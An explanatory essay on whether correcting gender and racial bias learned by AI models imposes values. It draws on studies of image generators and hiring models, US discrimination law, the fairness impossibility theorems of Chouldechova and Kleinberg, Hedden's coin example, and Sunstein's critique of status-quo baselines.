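# Is correcting an AI model's learned bias a value imposition that needs justification?

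## What a learned bias is and what it means to correct one

Developers train an AI model on text, images or records of past decisions. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the patterns in this data. Some of those patterns concern race, sex and other group traits, such as who holds which job, whose applications succeed and whose face appears next to words about crime. A learned bias is a pattern of this sort that departs from a stated standard, such as accuracy or equal treatment. A correction is a deliberate change that moves the model's outputs away from that pattern. Either the developer or the deployer, the company that puts the model to use, may make the correction.

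Some people object that such changes replace what the data contain with what the developer would like to be true. The usual reply is that the data, and the model built on them, already reflected somebody's choices. Both the objection and the reply depend on how a pattern gets from the world into a model's output.

### From data to output

Most chief executives are men, but the size of the majority depends on which executives are counted. Women made up 31% of American chief executives in 2023, according to the US labour statistics that *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses for comparison. Among the world's largest companies, the share is 6.8%, as calculated in *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies* (Hinchliffe, 2026).

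Training data picks up patterns like this from photographs and captions on the web. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined a public collection of some 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image models. Software found and labelled nearly 200 million people in the collection, of whom about 42% looked male and 35% female, with the rest mixed or unclear. An image model learns by linking words to pictures, so if the captions that mention a job mostly accompany pictures of men, a request for that job will mostly produce pictures of men.

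The researchers measured how strong the link is. For each of more than 2,000 social categories ("sailor", "homeowner" and so on), they calculated what share of the images whose captions contained the word showed women. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, produce up to 100 usable pictures per category. A straight-line fit from the share in the data to the share in the pictures accounted for a little under two thirds of the variation between categories. The figure was similar for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't establish causation, because nobody retrained a model on rebalanced data to see whether the pictures shifted. The remaining variation may come from indirect associations between words, or from the model amplifying the bias it learned.

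The pictures do exaggerate men's share of jobs. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), prompts for a CEO or CFO produced mostly men, roughly as the data would lead one to expect. Gupta and Brown used four versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, then compared them with the workforce. They found that 76.4% of the images showed men, and that women's share was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below their real share, depending on the version. Women make up 74% of American teachers but only 17% of the teachers in one version's pictures.

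Newer commercial systems vary more. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 13 of them the same 75 requests and found that the share of men ranged from 46.7% to 73.3%. Contreras describes the overall result as an amplification of stereotypes, which is only half right, because the systems tilted towards men in general. They drew too many men in male-dominated jobs (93%, against 81% in US labour data), but also slightly too many in female-dominated jobs (22.5% against 17%), where amplifying the stereotype would have produced too few.

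Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, describes a recruiting program that Amazon abandoned because it systematically scored men above women. Language models of the last few years mostly favour women. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed 13 models pairs of equally qualified applications for the same job, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. The one model from 2023 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. The jobs were entry-level, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would screen candidates for chief executive. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later adjustments caused the reversal. The timing is consistent with that, but they did not compare any model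 before and after adjustment.

A model can also favor women in one decision and men in another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave résumés to seven older models and found that, overall, they were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Yet five of the seven recommended lower pay for the woman. The researchers speculate about an "affirmative-action-like effect" in the hiring answers, which, if real, did not extend to salary.

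### Where a developer can intervene

Developers can correct a learned bias at several stages, whether in an image generator trained on web photographs or a hiring system trained on old personnel files. They can change the data, for example by adding pictures of women who run companies or removing some of the men. During training, they can penalise gaps between groups as well as ordinary errors. In post-training, a later stage, they can shape the model's behaviour with examples, ratings or written principles. After release, they can use hidden instructions, which the system adds to a user's request without displaying them, for example to vary the sex of the people pictured. If the output is a score, whoever sets the decision threshold, the score at which an applicant gets an interview, can move it.

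Some of these changes, called group-conscious corrections, use race, sex or another group trait directly, in training or when the model produces its output. Others alter the pattern without classifying anyone by group. For example, an employer that decides its model learned from prejudiced supervisors' ratings might switch to sales figures.

That example also shows why the phrase "uncorrected model" needs care. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, points out that a computer can't follow an instruction such as "pick good employees" until a person decides whether a good employee is someone who sells a lot, stays for years, or gets on with colleagues. Each definition yields a different model and a different list of people to hire. An uncorrected model is therefore one that many human choices have shaped, but whose outputs nobody has adjusted for the pattern in question.

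### Three situations that share one word

People call a model biased in at least three situations, and the case for a correction differs between them.

Some data misdescribe the world because they leave out part of the population, contain systematic errors, or record somebody's prejudice as fact, as with the supervisors' ratings. Kim calls this statistical bias, and it makes a model worse at its own task. An image generator that shows women in 17% of its pictures of teachers misrepresents the profession, whether the distortion came from the captions or arose during training.

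In other cases, the data are accurate but reflect injustice. Kim gives the example of a lender's model that predicts more defaults among Black borrowers because they earn less as a result of employers' discrimination. The prediction may be statistically sound, but a lender who acts on it extends that discrimination to loans. Better data will not help, because there is no error to correct.

Sometimes a pattern in the data is accurate and may not result from any wrongdoing, but is still unwanted in a particular use. About 95% of American preschool teachers are women. A school district that wants more men to apply will not want a recruitment poster that shows the same proportion, even if it doesn't object to how that proportion arose.

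A real case can involve more than one of these situations, as the chief executive example does. Suppose a generator shows women in 10% of its pictures of American chief executives. Raising the figure to 31% corrects an inaccuracy. Raising it from 31% to 50% needs a different reason, either that women's low share reflects unfair treatment or that equal numbers suit the purpose better. Two people can agree on every measurement of the model and still disagree about the second change because they have different explanations for why so few women run companies.

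Other patterns are hard to classify. Girrbach and colleagues found that people who looked Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as expected from their share of the collection. That could reflect crime itself, which events photographers cover, or how people write captions. The collection doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

### Why lawyers speak of affirmative action

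Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when an employer turns down an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice, whatever its intent, falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. To justify such a practice, an employer must show that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. A filter that rejects every résumé with a two-year gap applies the same rule to men and women, but it may well exclude more mothers than fathers.

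Affirmative action means taking group membership into account to raise the share or standing of a disadvantaged group. It can mean advertising a post more widely so that more women hear of it, or reserving places. Kaiser Aluminum, for example, gave Black workers at least half the places in a training programme until their share of the plant's skilled jobs, then 1.83%, roughly matched their 39% share of the local labour force. President Lyndon Johnson gave the classic defence in a 1965 speech, saying that nobody could take a person hobbled by chains for years, bring him to the start of a race, and call the contest fair. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, cites the speech in its discussion of algorithmic fairness.

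Bent and Kim both report a consensus that hiding race and sex from a model fails to prevent disparate impact, because other details stand in for the missing trait. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, for example, a postal code reveals a good deal about race. To counteract the effect, a developer has to look at the trait and adjust for it, which invites the charge of disparate treatment.

Chander (2017), in *The Racist Algorithm?*, embraced the comparison. The essay reviews the law professor Frank Pasquale's book about secret corporate algorithms, and Chander thought secrecy was the wrong target. Programmers have to write their instructions down, which leaves less room for unconscious prejudice than a hiring manager's gut feeling does. But even a transparent program with neutral rules will discriminate if it learns from data that reflects discrimination. Chander's remedy, which he called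 "algorithmic affirmative action", was to design algorithms in race- and gender-conscious ways that account for the discrimination in their data.

Bent uses a hypothetical city to show why the name worries lawyers. The city promotes firefighters by a written exam and a field test. It discovers that the written exam predicts success well for white candidates and the field test predicts it well for everyone else, so it weights the two differently by race. Federal law forbids that, however good the city's reasons. A learning algorithm with access to race may arrive at much the same weighting by itself, and some fairness techniques do it on purpose. The Partnership on AI similarly says that an adjustment that uses race inside a formula works like a point system, even if its designers never thought of it as affirmative action.

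### Three claims to judge separately

To ask whether a correction imposes values, and so needs a justification, is to run together three claims:

1. A correction expresses values.
2. Leaving the learned pattern in place expresses values too.
3. The burden of justification falls on whoever corrects the model, and whoever leaves it alone owes no reasons.

It is hard to deny that a correction expresses values, since anyone who changes an output needs a target. Even a developer who only brings the pictures of teachers up to 74% female has decided that the pictures should match a workforce, and that the workforce should be America's. But hardly anyone objects to accuracy as a value. The complaint that a correction imposes values has more force against a target of 50% women for chief executives, where the developer is aiming at something other than matching the facts.

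Whether inaction expresses values is more contested. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures with two commercial image generators, one from Google and one from OpenAI, using the prompts "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases. Google's generator produced mostly women and OpenAI's mostly men, and in both more than 96% of the people looked white. Balestri calls such an output "a normative statement" about who counts as a default person. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that neither gender skew just reflects what "a person" looks like, because the two companies' choices led to opposite results. It does not show that anyone at either company held a view about who the default person should be, and a sceptic can reply that an unintended result expresses no values.

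Kim objects to defending a correction under the legal label of affirmative action, because doing so assumes that the correction is discrimination and needs justification. Several models can perform equally well and still pick different people, so a rejected applicant cannot point to one correct model that would have given them the job. On Kim's view, the first question is whether a given change discriminates against anyone, and many changes, such as filling gaps in the data, do not.

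Kim argues that an uncorrected model isn't a neutral starting point. This removes one reason for asking only those who correct a model to justify their choice. But a person can agree that both correcting a model and leaving it alone express values, and still hold that sorting people by race or sex always needs a special reason. On that view, only group-conscious corrections would need extra justification. A developer who replaced prejudiced ratings with sales figures would have no more to explain than one who changed nothing.

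## The standard that turns a pattern into a bias

Women held 7.8% of American aerospace engineering jobs and 97% of jobs in speech and language pathology, according to the labour statistics in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017). Both professions are biased relative to the whole population, which is about half female. Whether either is biased relative to a moral standard depends on why the shares are so lopsided and what a fair distribution of jobs would look like, neither of which the percentages show.

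### Bias as departure from a norm

Danks and London use "bias" in an old, neutral sense to mean any deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The car may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic but be badly biased relative to traffic across the United States, where its makers want it to be used, because it has learned local driving customs.

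A developer can also introduce a statistical bias on purpose. Danks and London imagine a program that helps decide who gets health care. If existing patterns of care are unjust, a program that learns from them will help keep them going. Its developers might therefore train it on data that reflect the distribution of care they think is right. The program is then biased by the statistical standard but not by the moral one.

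A common objection to corrections is that they replace one bias with another. In the neutral sense of "bias", this is always true but hardly matters, because any change to an output deviates from the previous output. The objection matters only if the correction departs from a standard that the model ought to meet.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly builds that "ought" into his account of bias. In his 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, he holds that objectionable bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Kishore (2024), in a review of the book, explains that a mere convention or statistical average doesn't count as such a norm, and gives the example of an Uber driver who accepts every booking except those from Black women. The driver systematically violates a moral norm against discrimination. On Kelly's account, the small share of women in aerospace is not objectionable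 merely because it differs from their share of the population, and anyone who calls it objectionable has to name a norm that it violates.

Kelly's account may be too broad. A review of his book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, equally often against both teams. The errors are systematic and break the rules, yet most people would call the referee incompetent rather than biased. In response to cases like this, such as a person who makes the same mistake in every long division, Kelly says that he is sharpening the ordinary concept for theoretical purposes and that some mismatch with everyday usage is acceptable. He also distinguishes an innocent sense of the word, as in "a biased coin", from the accusing one, though Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing an innocent sense.

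None of this matters much for disputes about race and sex in AI models, where the complaint is nearly always that one group fares worse than another. Kelly's account helps there because it explains why an accusation of bias so often meets a counter-accusation. Two people can each reason correctly from their own standard and disagree about which image generator is biased. Someone who thinks pictures of American chief executives should match the workforce will see a bias in a generator that shows 50% women, while someone who thinks they should show equal numbers of men and women will see one in a generator that shows 31%.

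Critics who call a corrected model biased have chosen a standard, just as the developer who corrected it did. This doesn't mean the two standards are equally good, and Kelly, who thinks the relevant norms are objective, would deny that they must be.

### Two assumptions about the data

Suppose a college decides that equally able applicants should have equal chances of admission. To apply this standard, it needs to know how able each applicant is, which it can't observe directly.

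Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the traits that a decision ought to turn on from the measurements that are available. A college may care about perseverance, for example, but what it has is a questionnaire on which applicants rate their own. To get from the measurements to the traits, people usually make one of two assumptions:

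- "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements reflect the traits closely enough. Applicants with similar scores have similar ability.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups have roughly the same spread of ability. If their scores differ, the difference comes from the measurement.

Often nobody can check which assumption is true. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending. If the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be too high relative to other groups', and so will the predictions of a model trained on the records. Correcting this would require the true rates, which usually can't be measured.

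Changing the assumption can reverse the judgment of a correction. Suppose two groups of 100 people each apply to a college with 80 places. Its records show 50 qualified applicants in group A and 30 in group B. The college admits those 80 applicants under an accuracy rule, but 40 from each group under an equal-rate rule.

If the records are right, the equal-rate rule makes the college reject ten qualified people from group A and admit ten unqualified people from group B. But if the records wrongly list ten people in group A as qualified and miss ten qualified people in group B, each group has 40 qualified members, and the equal-rate rule matches the true shares.

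Matching the shares does not guarantee that the college admits the right people, however. It will admit them if the test was too easy on everyone in group A and too hard on everyone in group B but still ranked people correctly within each group, because the top 40 in each group are then exactly the qualified ones. But the errors may instead have fallen on people at random, so that the college can't tell which ten in group A have undeserved credit or which ten of the other 70 in group B deserve credit. If it has to draw at random among people with the same record, it will on average admit 32 qualified people from group A and between 31 and 32 from group B.

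The table shows how many of the 80 people admitted are really qualified in each case.

| Rule | Records right | Records wrong, ranking within groups right | Records wrong, errors at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule (50 and 30) | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Equal-rate rule (40 and 40) | 70 | 80 | about 63 |

In the last column the groups really are equal, but the equal-rate rule produces the worse class. Correcting group totals improves the selection only if the error is mainly between the groups. Friedler and colleagues define structural bias similarly, as measurement that distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them.

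Both assumptions can also be false at once. If the true numbers were 45 and 35, the records would exaggerate a real gap. The accuracy rule would give group A five places too many, and the equal-rate rule would give group B five too many.

Friedler and colleagues point out that "we're all equal" can also be read as a decision rather than a belief. A college may accept that one group is less prepared, attribute this to things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of their neighbourhood schools, and choose to disregard it. This changes the justification but not the mathematics. Proof that the records are accurate would then be no objection to admitting 40 from each group. The college would need a moral argument for admitting ten less prepared people, which better measurement would not supply. Opponents of a correction often attack the factual claim when its defenders are making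 the moral one, or the other way round.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that some writers are mistaken to describe the conflict as one between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups, since a person can express either assumption in terms of individuals or groups. That seems right for the applicants. Those who favour 50 and 30 and those who favour 40 and 40 may both want to treat equally able people alike, and disagree only about who is equally able.

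### Three ways to compare groups

Researchers have turned the idea of equal treatment into statistical criteria, and much of their debate grew out of one program. COMPAS scores criminal defendants by how likely they are to reoffend, and courts in several parts of the United States have used it in decisions about release, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. They had applied different criteria, of which three kinds matter most here:

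- Demographic parity holds if the same share of each group receives a given decision, such as a job offer or a high-risk rating.
- Calibration holds if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no rating, the closest equivalent is equal precision: of the people whom the program flags as high-risk, the same share in each group go on to reoffend.
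- Equal error rates hold if the program makes both kinds of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend. The false negative rate is the share missed among those who do.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on how many people the program wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffended, which a judge reading the rating wants to know. The false positive rate is the share of those who did not reoffend whom the program flagged anyway, and people who stayed out of trouble have reason to complain about it.

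The right criterion may depend on the use. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime, where it would mean flagging the same share of each group regardless of what its members went on to do. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, similarly proposes that regulators make fairness the main standard for systems that allocate benefits and accuracy the main standard for systems that inform punishment. The proposal leaves open which kind of fairness or accuracy to measure.

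### Why no program can satisfy them all

Chouldechova showed that the clash over COMPAS followed from arithmetic. In a group of N people, p is the base rate, meaning the share who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision.

The program catches all reoffenders except the share FNR, so it makes N × p × (1 − FNR) correct flags. It also flags the share FPR of everyone else, which makes N × (1 − p) × FPR wrong flags. Since PPV is the correct share of all flags, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Put the two counts into that ratio, and N cancels:

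(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and in both the precision is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the program catches 400 of them. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it also wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 20%. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, the program catches 240 of 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 60 of the other 700 people, or 8.6%.

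A developer can equalize the false positive rates, but only by creating another difference between the groups. Raising the rate in the lower-risk group to 20% means flagging 140 harmless people there instead of 60. Precision in that group drops to 63%, so a flag is less reliable there than in the other group. Lowering the rate in the higher-risk group to 8.6%, with precision still at 80%, means missing about two thirds of its reoffenders. In the COMPAS data, from one Florida county, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Those rates come from records whose accuracy can be disputed, and so can the size of the difference, but the identity holds for whatever base rates the program's users accept.

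Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no rating at a particular cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required the scores to be calibrated within each group, and the average score to be the same in both groups among people who reoffend and also among people who don't. Scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

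A few lines of algebra show why. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of those who reoffend and x the average score of those who don't. Then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. If x and y are the same for two groups with different base rates, the equation holds for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that satisfying all the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Replacing the program with a person would not help, since the theorem applies to any way of assigning the scores, including a judge's intuition.

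When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a model will fail at least one of these criteria whether or not it has been corrected, so somebody has to decide which failure to accept. That choice looks like a moral dilemma only if fairness requires meeting every criterion.

### Does fairness require these criteria?

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the proposed statistical criteria are not requirements of fairness. He tests eleven of them on a case in which nobody could suspect prejudice. Each person randomly receives a weighted coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half. It ignores the rooms. No other method could predict better, and it is hard to see how anyone could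 object to this one.

Suppose that room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten coins labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The program's record in the two rooms is still very different:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
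| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Of the eleven criteria, the program satisfies only calibration. It violates the others, including demographic parity, equal precision and equal error rates. This happens because room B has more borderline cases, with coins whose chance of heads is close to one half, and any predictor will make more mistakes on those. Since the program is fair and violates these ten criteria, Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require them. Long (2020) had already argued, in *Fairness in machine learning*, against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

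Hedden thinks calibration is different. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance for men and a 50% chance for women, anybody who used the scores sensibly would have to treat a man and a woman differently even when they had the same score. He does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness.

People do not come with labels, though, so a hiring model has to estimate an applicant's chances from the records of people who are similar in certain respects, and somebody has to choose those respects. Race and sex also influence the traits used in the estimate, whereas the room has no influence on the coin. Hedden acknowledges these differences but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't always necessary. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *People Are Not Coins* accepts this but argues that his argument doesn't apply to most current automated decision systems,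 and that the criteria may still be necessary for some of them.

Calibration is also disputed as a test of bias. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't treat a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias, and that algorithms shouldn't be held to a stricter standard. If so, a developer may in principle adjust a trained model to even out false positive rates between groups.

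Another of Hedden's examples shows that accuracy can conflict with a ban on using group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but it is known that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. Calibrated scores then have to depend on the room. A program that ignores the rooms would give every coin the same score, which would be wrong for both groups. Hedden leans towards keeping calibration and giving up blindness to group membership. A correction that uses race or sex can therefore improve accuracy, for instance where the same test result predicts different outcomes for men and women.

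Hedden's conclusion is about predictions, so it doesn't rule out correcting how people use them. He suggests that a court or a lender could leave the scores alone and apply different cutoffs to different groups, although this raises its own legal problems. He also suggests that a government could use taxes or reparations to change the conditions behind the scores. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, puts even less weight on the statistics because he thinks they have at best a nebulous relationship to what happens to people. For example, a high-risk rating that gets someone a place on a treatment programme affects them very differently from one that sends them to jail.

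Hedden argues persuasively that a gap in error rates does not, by itself, show that a model is unfair. As he says, the gap may still be evidence of unfairness, and the strength of that evidence depends on facts about the groups, such as how many borderline cases each contains. A developer who wants to close such a gap should therefore be able to say what caused it or what harm it does.

### Is accuracy a neutral standard?

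Accuracy can seem like a safer standard because most of the criteria are so contestable. The argument is that the facts set the target, so a developer who aims only at accuracy imposes nothing on anyone.

One difficulty is that "accuracy" can mean several things. A program translating from Finnish, which has a single word for "he" and "she", may have to pick an English pronoun for an unnamed American chief executive. Women are 31% of American chief executives. If the program always writes "he", it will be right 69% of the time, which is the best it can do without further information, but its translations will present all these executives as men. If it writes "she" in a random 31% of cases, its translations will reflect the real proportion of women, but it will get only about 57% of individual cases right. Both policies are accurate in a reasonable sense, and the facts don't determine which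 sense matters.

A deeper difficulty is that errors have consequences, and someone has to weigh them. Philosophers of science call this the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner made a version of it in 1953, and Heather Douglas revived it in 2000. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a program that detects human shapes. A fairly high error rate is tolerable if the program switches on an office light, but not if it tells a self-driving car when to brake.

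We can weigh these harms exactly. Suppose that a tool estimates a defendant's chance of reoffending as q, that the court detains everyone the tool flags, and that releasing a reoffender is r times as bad as detaining a harmless person. If detaining a harmless person counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 1 − q from detaining the defendant and q × r from releasing them. Flagging the defendant is therefore better when q × r is greater than 1 − q, which means when q is above 1/(1 + r).

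Chouldechova cites estimates of r from 2.6 to more than 15. At 2.6, the tool should flag anyone with a chance above 28%, and at 15, anyone above about 6%. Someone who took literally the maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer would set r at one tenth and the cutoff at 91%. A developer who minimises the number of errors has set r at 1 and the cutoff at 50%. That is also a moral judgment, though the developer may not have noticed making it.

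A defender of neutrality can answer that the model should only report probabilities and leave the cutoff to a judge or an employer. Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, thinks this may preserve some value-free core but would make the programs far less useful, since people mostly want them to classify, rank or decide. The proposal helps even less with the image generators and chatbots that many corrections concern. When a user asks for a picture of a chief executive, the image generator has to give that person a particular appearance.

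Johnson also doubts that the core is value-free. Any finite set of data fits indefinitely many hypotheses, so a learning program needs assumptions that go beyond the data, such as a preference for simpler explanations. Defenders of value-free science reply that values like simplicity and consistency are purely intellectual, because they help people find the truth. Johnson counters that researchers testing a sleeping drug took the male metabolism as the standard case, and women ended up with doses that were too high. The assumption made the research simpler, but it also brought in a social judgment about whose body is normal.

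Sterkenburg disputes part of this reasoning. Data can leave a choice open without social or moral values filling the gap, because engineers often have good theoretical reasons for preferring one learning method to another. But Sterkenburg agrees with the conclusion, because nobody can turn those theoretical reasons into a working program without making some value judgments.

Accuracy, then, is not free of values, but hardly anyone disputes it as a standard, so it needs much less defence than a contested target such as equal numbers. The appeal to accuracy is strongest against a correction that makes a model's output false, and much weaker as a reason to keep an existing cutoff or an existing choice between two kinds of error.

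Philosophers also dispute whether inaccuracy is a bias at all. According to the review of Kelly's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, misleading evidence does not make anyone biased. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were wrong, but it would be odd to call them biased, because their beliefs fit the evidence they had. By the same reasoning, a model that faithfully reproduces distorted records is mistaken but not biased. That would change whom to blame, but it would hardly weaken the case for fixing the model, since a hospital or an employer has reason to avoid mistakes whether or not they count as bias.

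### Can an accurate generalisation wrong someone?

The doubts so far about using accuracy as the standard concern what accuracy means and who weighs the errors. Some philosophers go further and argue that an accurate, well-supported generalisation can still wrong the person it is applied to.

In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the case to the debate in 2011, and Hedden mentions it as a possible example of a belief that is objectionable in itself, whatever the believer goes on to do.

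If nearly every Black person in the club that evening worked there, the evidence would have favored the guess that Franklin did too. Gendler sees a dilemma for people in a society where race and status are correlated. They risk insulting someone like Franklin if they use the correlation, and they lose information that would make their guesses more accurate if they refuse to use it.

Rima Basu sides with Franklin, arguing that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if the evidence supports it and nobody ever acts on it. A related position, called moral encroachment, is that a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher. A 95% chance of being right may be enough to justify a belief about tomorrow's weather but not the belief that a particular Black man at a club is a servant.

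Critics reply that ordinary standards of evidence already explain what went wrong. Georgi Gardiner has defended this kind of answer. Franklin later recalled that the club's attendants all wore uniforms, so the woman overlooked better evidence than his race. If she had considered everything, the critics say, her belief would have been reasonable and only her treatment of him would have been wrong. Jessie Munton finds a fault in the generalisation itself, without appealing to morality. A correct statistic can still mislead people who apply it where it doesn't hold, or who mistake a product of changeable conditions for a permanent fact.

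The two sides will often recommend the same thing to an employer with a screening model. Suppose the model marks women down because, on average, women in the firm's records left sooner than men. On Basu's view, a woman who would have stayed for twenty years has a complaint even if the average is exactly right. On Gardiner's view, she has one if the employer could have looked at her own work history and didn't. Either way, the employer should replace the generalisation about women with evidence about her.

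The two views differ when no better evidence is available. Basu's argument still counts against relying on the average, and it could justify a correction that makes the model's predictions slightly worse. Her critics would accept the prediction and ask separately whether it is fair to act on it. Their approach may suit AI systems better because it doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs, and it is at least doubtful that models do. The employer certainly acts on the score, and the applicant can object to that action.

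Neither approach helps much with the pictures of chief executives, because the people in them are invented and no particular person is misjudged. Someone who wants to raise the share of women from 31% to 50% therefore can't argue that the lower figure is unfair to the women pictured. They would have to argue from what the pictures lead viewers to expect.

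## Whether an uncorrected model is neutral

People who would rather leave an image generator uncorrected often feel no need to give a reason, because nobody seems to have chosen the pictures it produces by default. They treat this output as the baseline, where no one has intervened, and ask for a defence only of changes to it, such as showing more women as chief executives. American lawyers have argued for decades about a similar assumption in disputes over wages and working hours.

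### The baseline in *Lochner*

In 1905, in *Lochner v. New York*, the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. The majority thought the law interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to agree on their own terms. The Court used similar reasoning against minimum wage laws and other protections for workers until 1937.

Critics usually complain that the judges overrode elected legislatures, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a different criticism in a 1987 article, "Lochner's Legacy". *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003) summarises it as the claim that the judges treated the market as natural, when the common law (the rules of property, contract and injury developed by courts) had in fact constructed it. Because they used that market as the baseline for judging legislation, they saw a law that shifted money or power towards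 workers as interfering with a distribution that they thought was free of interference.

Suppose a baker works seventy hours a week because he can't otherwise afford to eat. Property law lets a shopkeeper withhold food until the baker pays, and contract law holds the baker to the terms he accepted. Under different rules he might have bargained for shorter hours. A limit on working hours therefore changes a distribution that the law had already helped to produce. The US Supreme Court had treated the absence of a minimum wage as neutral, but when it upheld a minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* in 1937, it described that absence as in effect "a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

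*The Constitution of Reasons* (West, 1994), a review of a later book by Sunstein, explains that Sunstein calls the mistake "status quo neutrality". He still wants government to be neutral, but by this he means that it can give public reasons for what it does, and deferring to the status quo is not a reason. In a 1990 essay for The American Prospect, Sunstein applied the point to race and sex. The Supreme Court of the late 1980s was hostile to affirmative action and lenient towards covert discrimination, and he thought both attitudes came from a belief that the existing distribution of advantages between groups needs no defence.

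Scholars dispute whether the judges of the *Lochner* era really thought this way, and Bernstein's article tests the historical claims. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, conceded that "Lochner's Legacy" was not a work of legal history but maintained that the Court's narrow view of what legislatures could do was closely connected with its use of common-law baselines. The argument about AI models depends only on Sunstein's logic, which would hold even if no judge had ever made the mistake.

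### From wages to training data

A developer has already shaped a model's raw output by choosing which data to use and what the model should predict. Other choices would have led to other output, so a defender of the raw output is wrong to say that the developer has not yet done anything. Keeping the output means keeping the result of those choices. Correcting it adds another choice, but the fact that the raw output came first is not a reason to prefer it.

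Sunstein's reasoning means only that a developer has to compare the reasons for correcting the model with the reasons for leaving it uncorrected, as the Court should have done with the bakers' hours. It doesn't show that the output is unjust or that any particular correction would improve it.

Wages and training data also differ in a way that helps the defender. An hour of a baker's work probably has no correct price apart from some set of rules about property and bargaining. But there is a correct figure for how many women run American companies, whatever a developer does, and a model may reproduce it. If raw outputs generally matched the world, they would be neutral in a useful sense, because the facts, not the developer, would have determined them.

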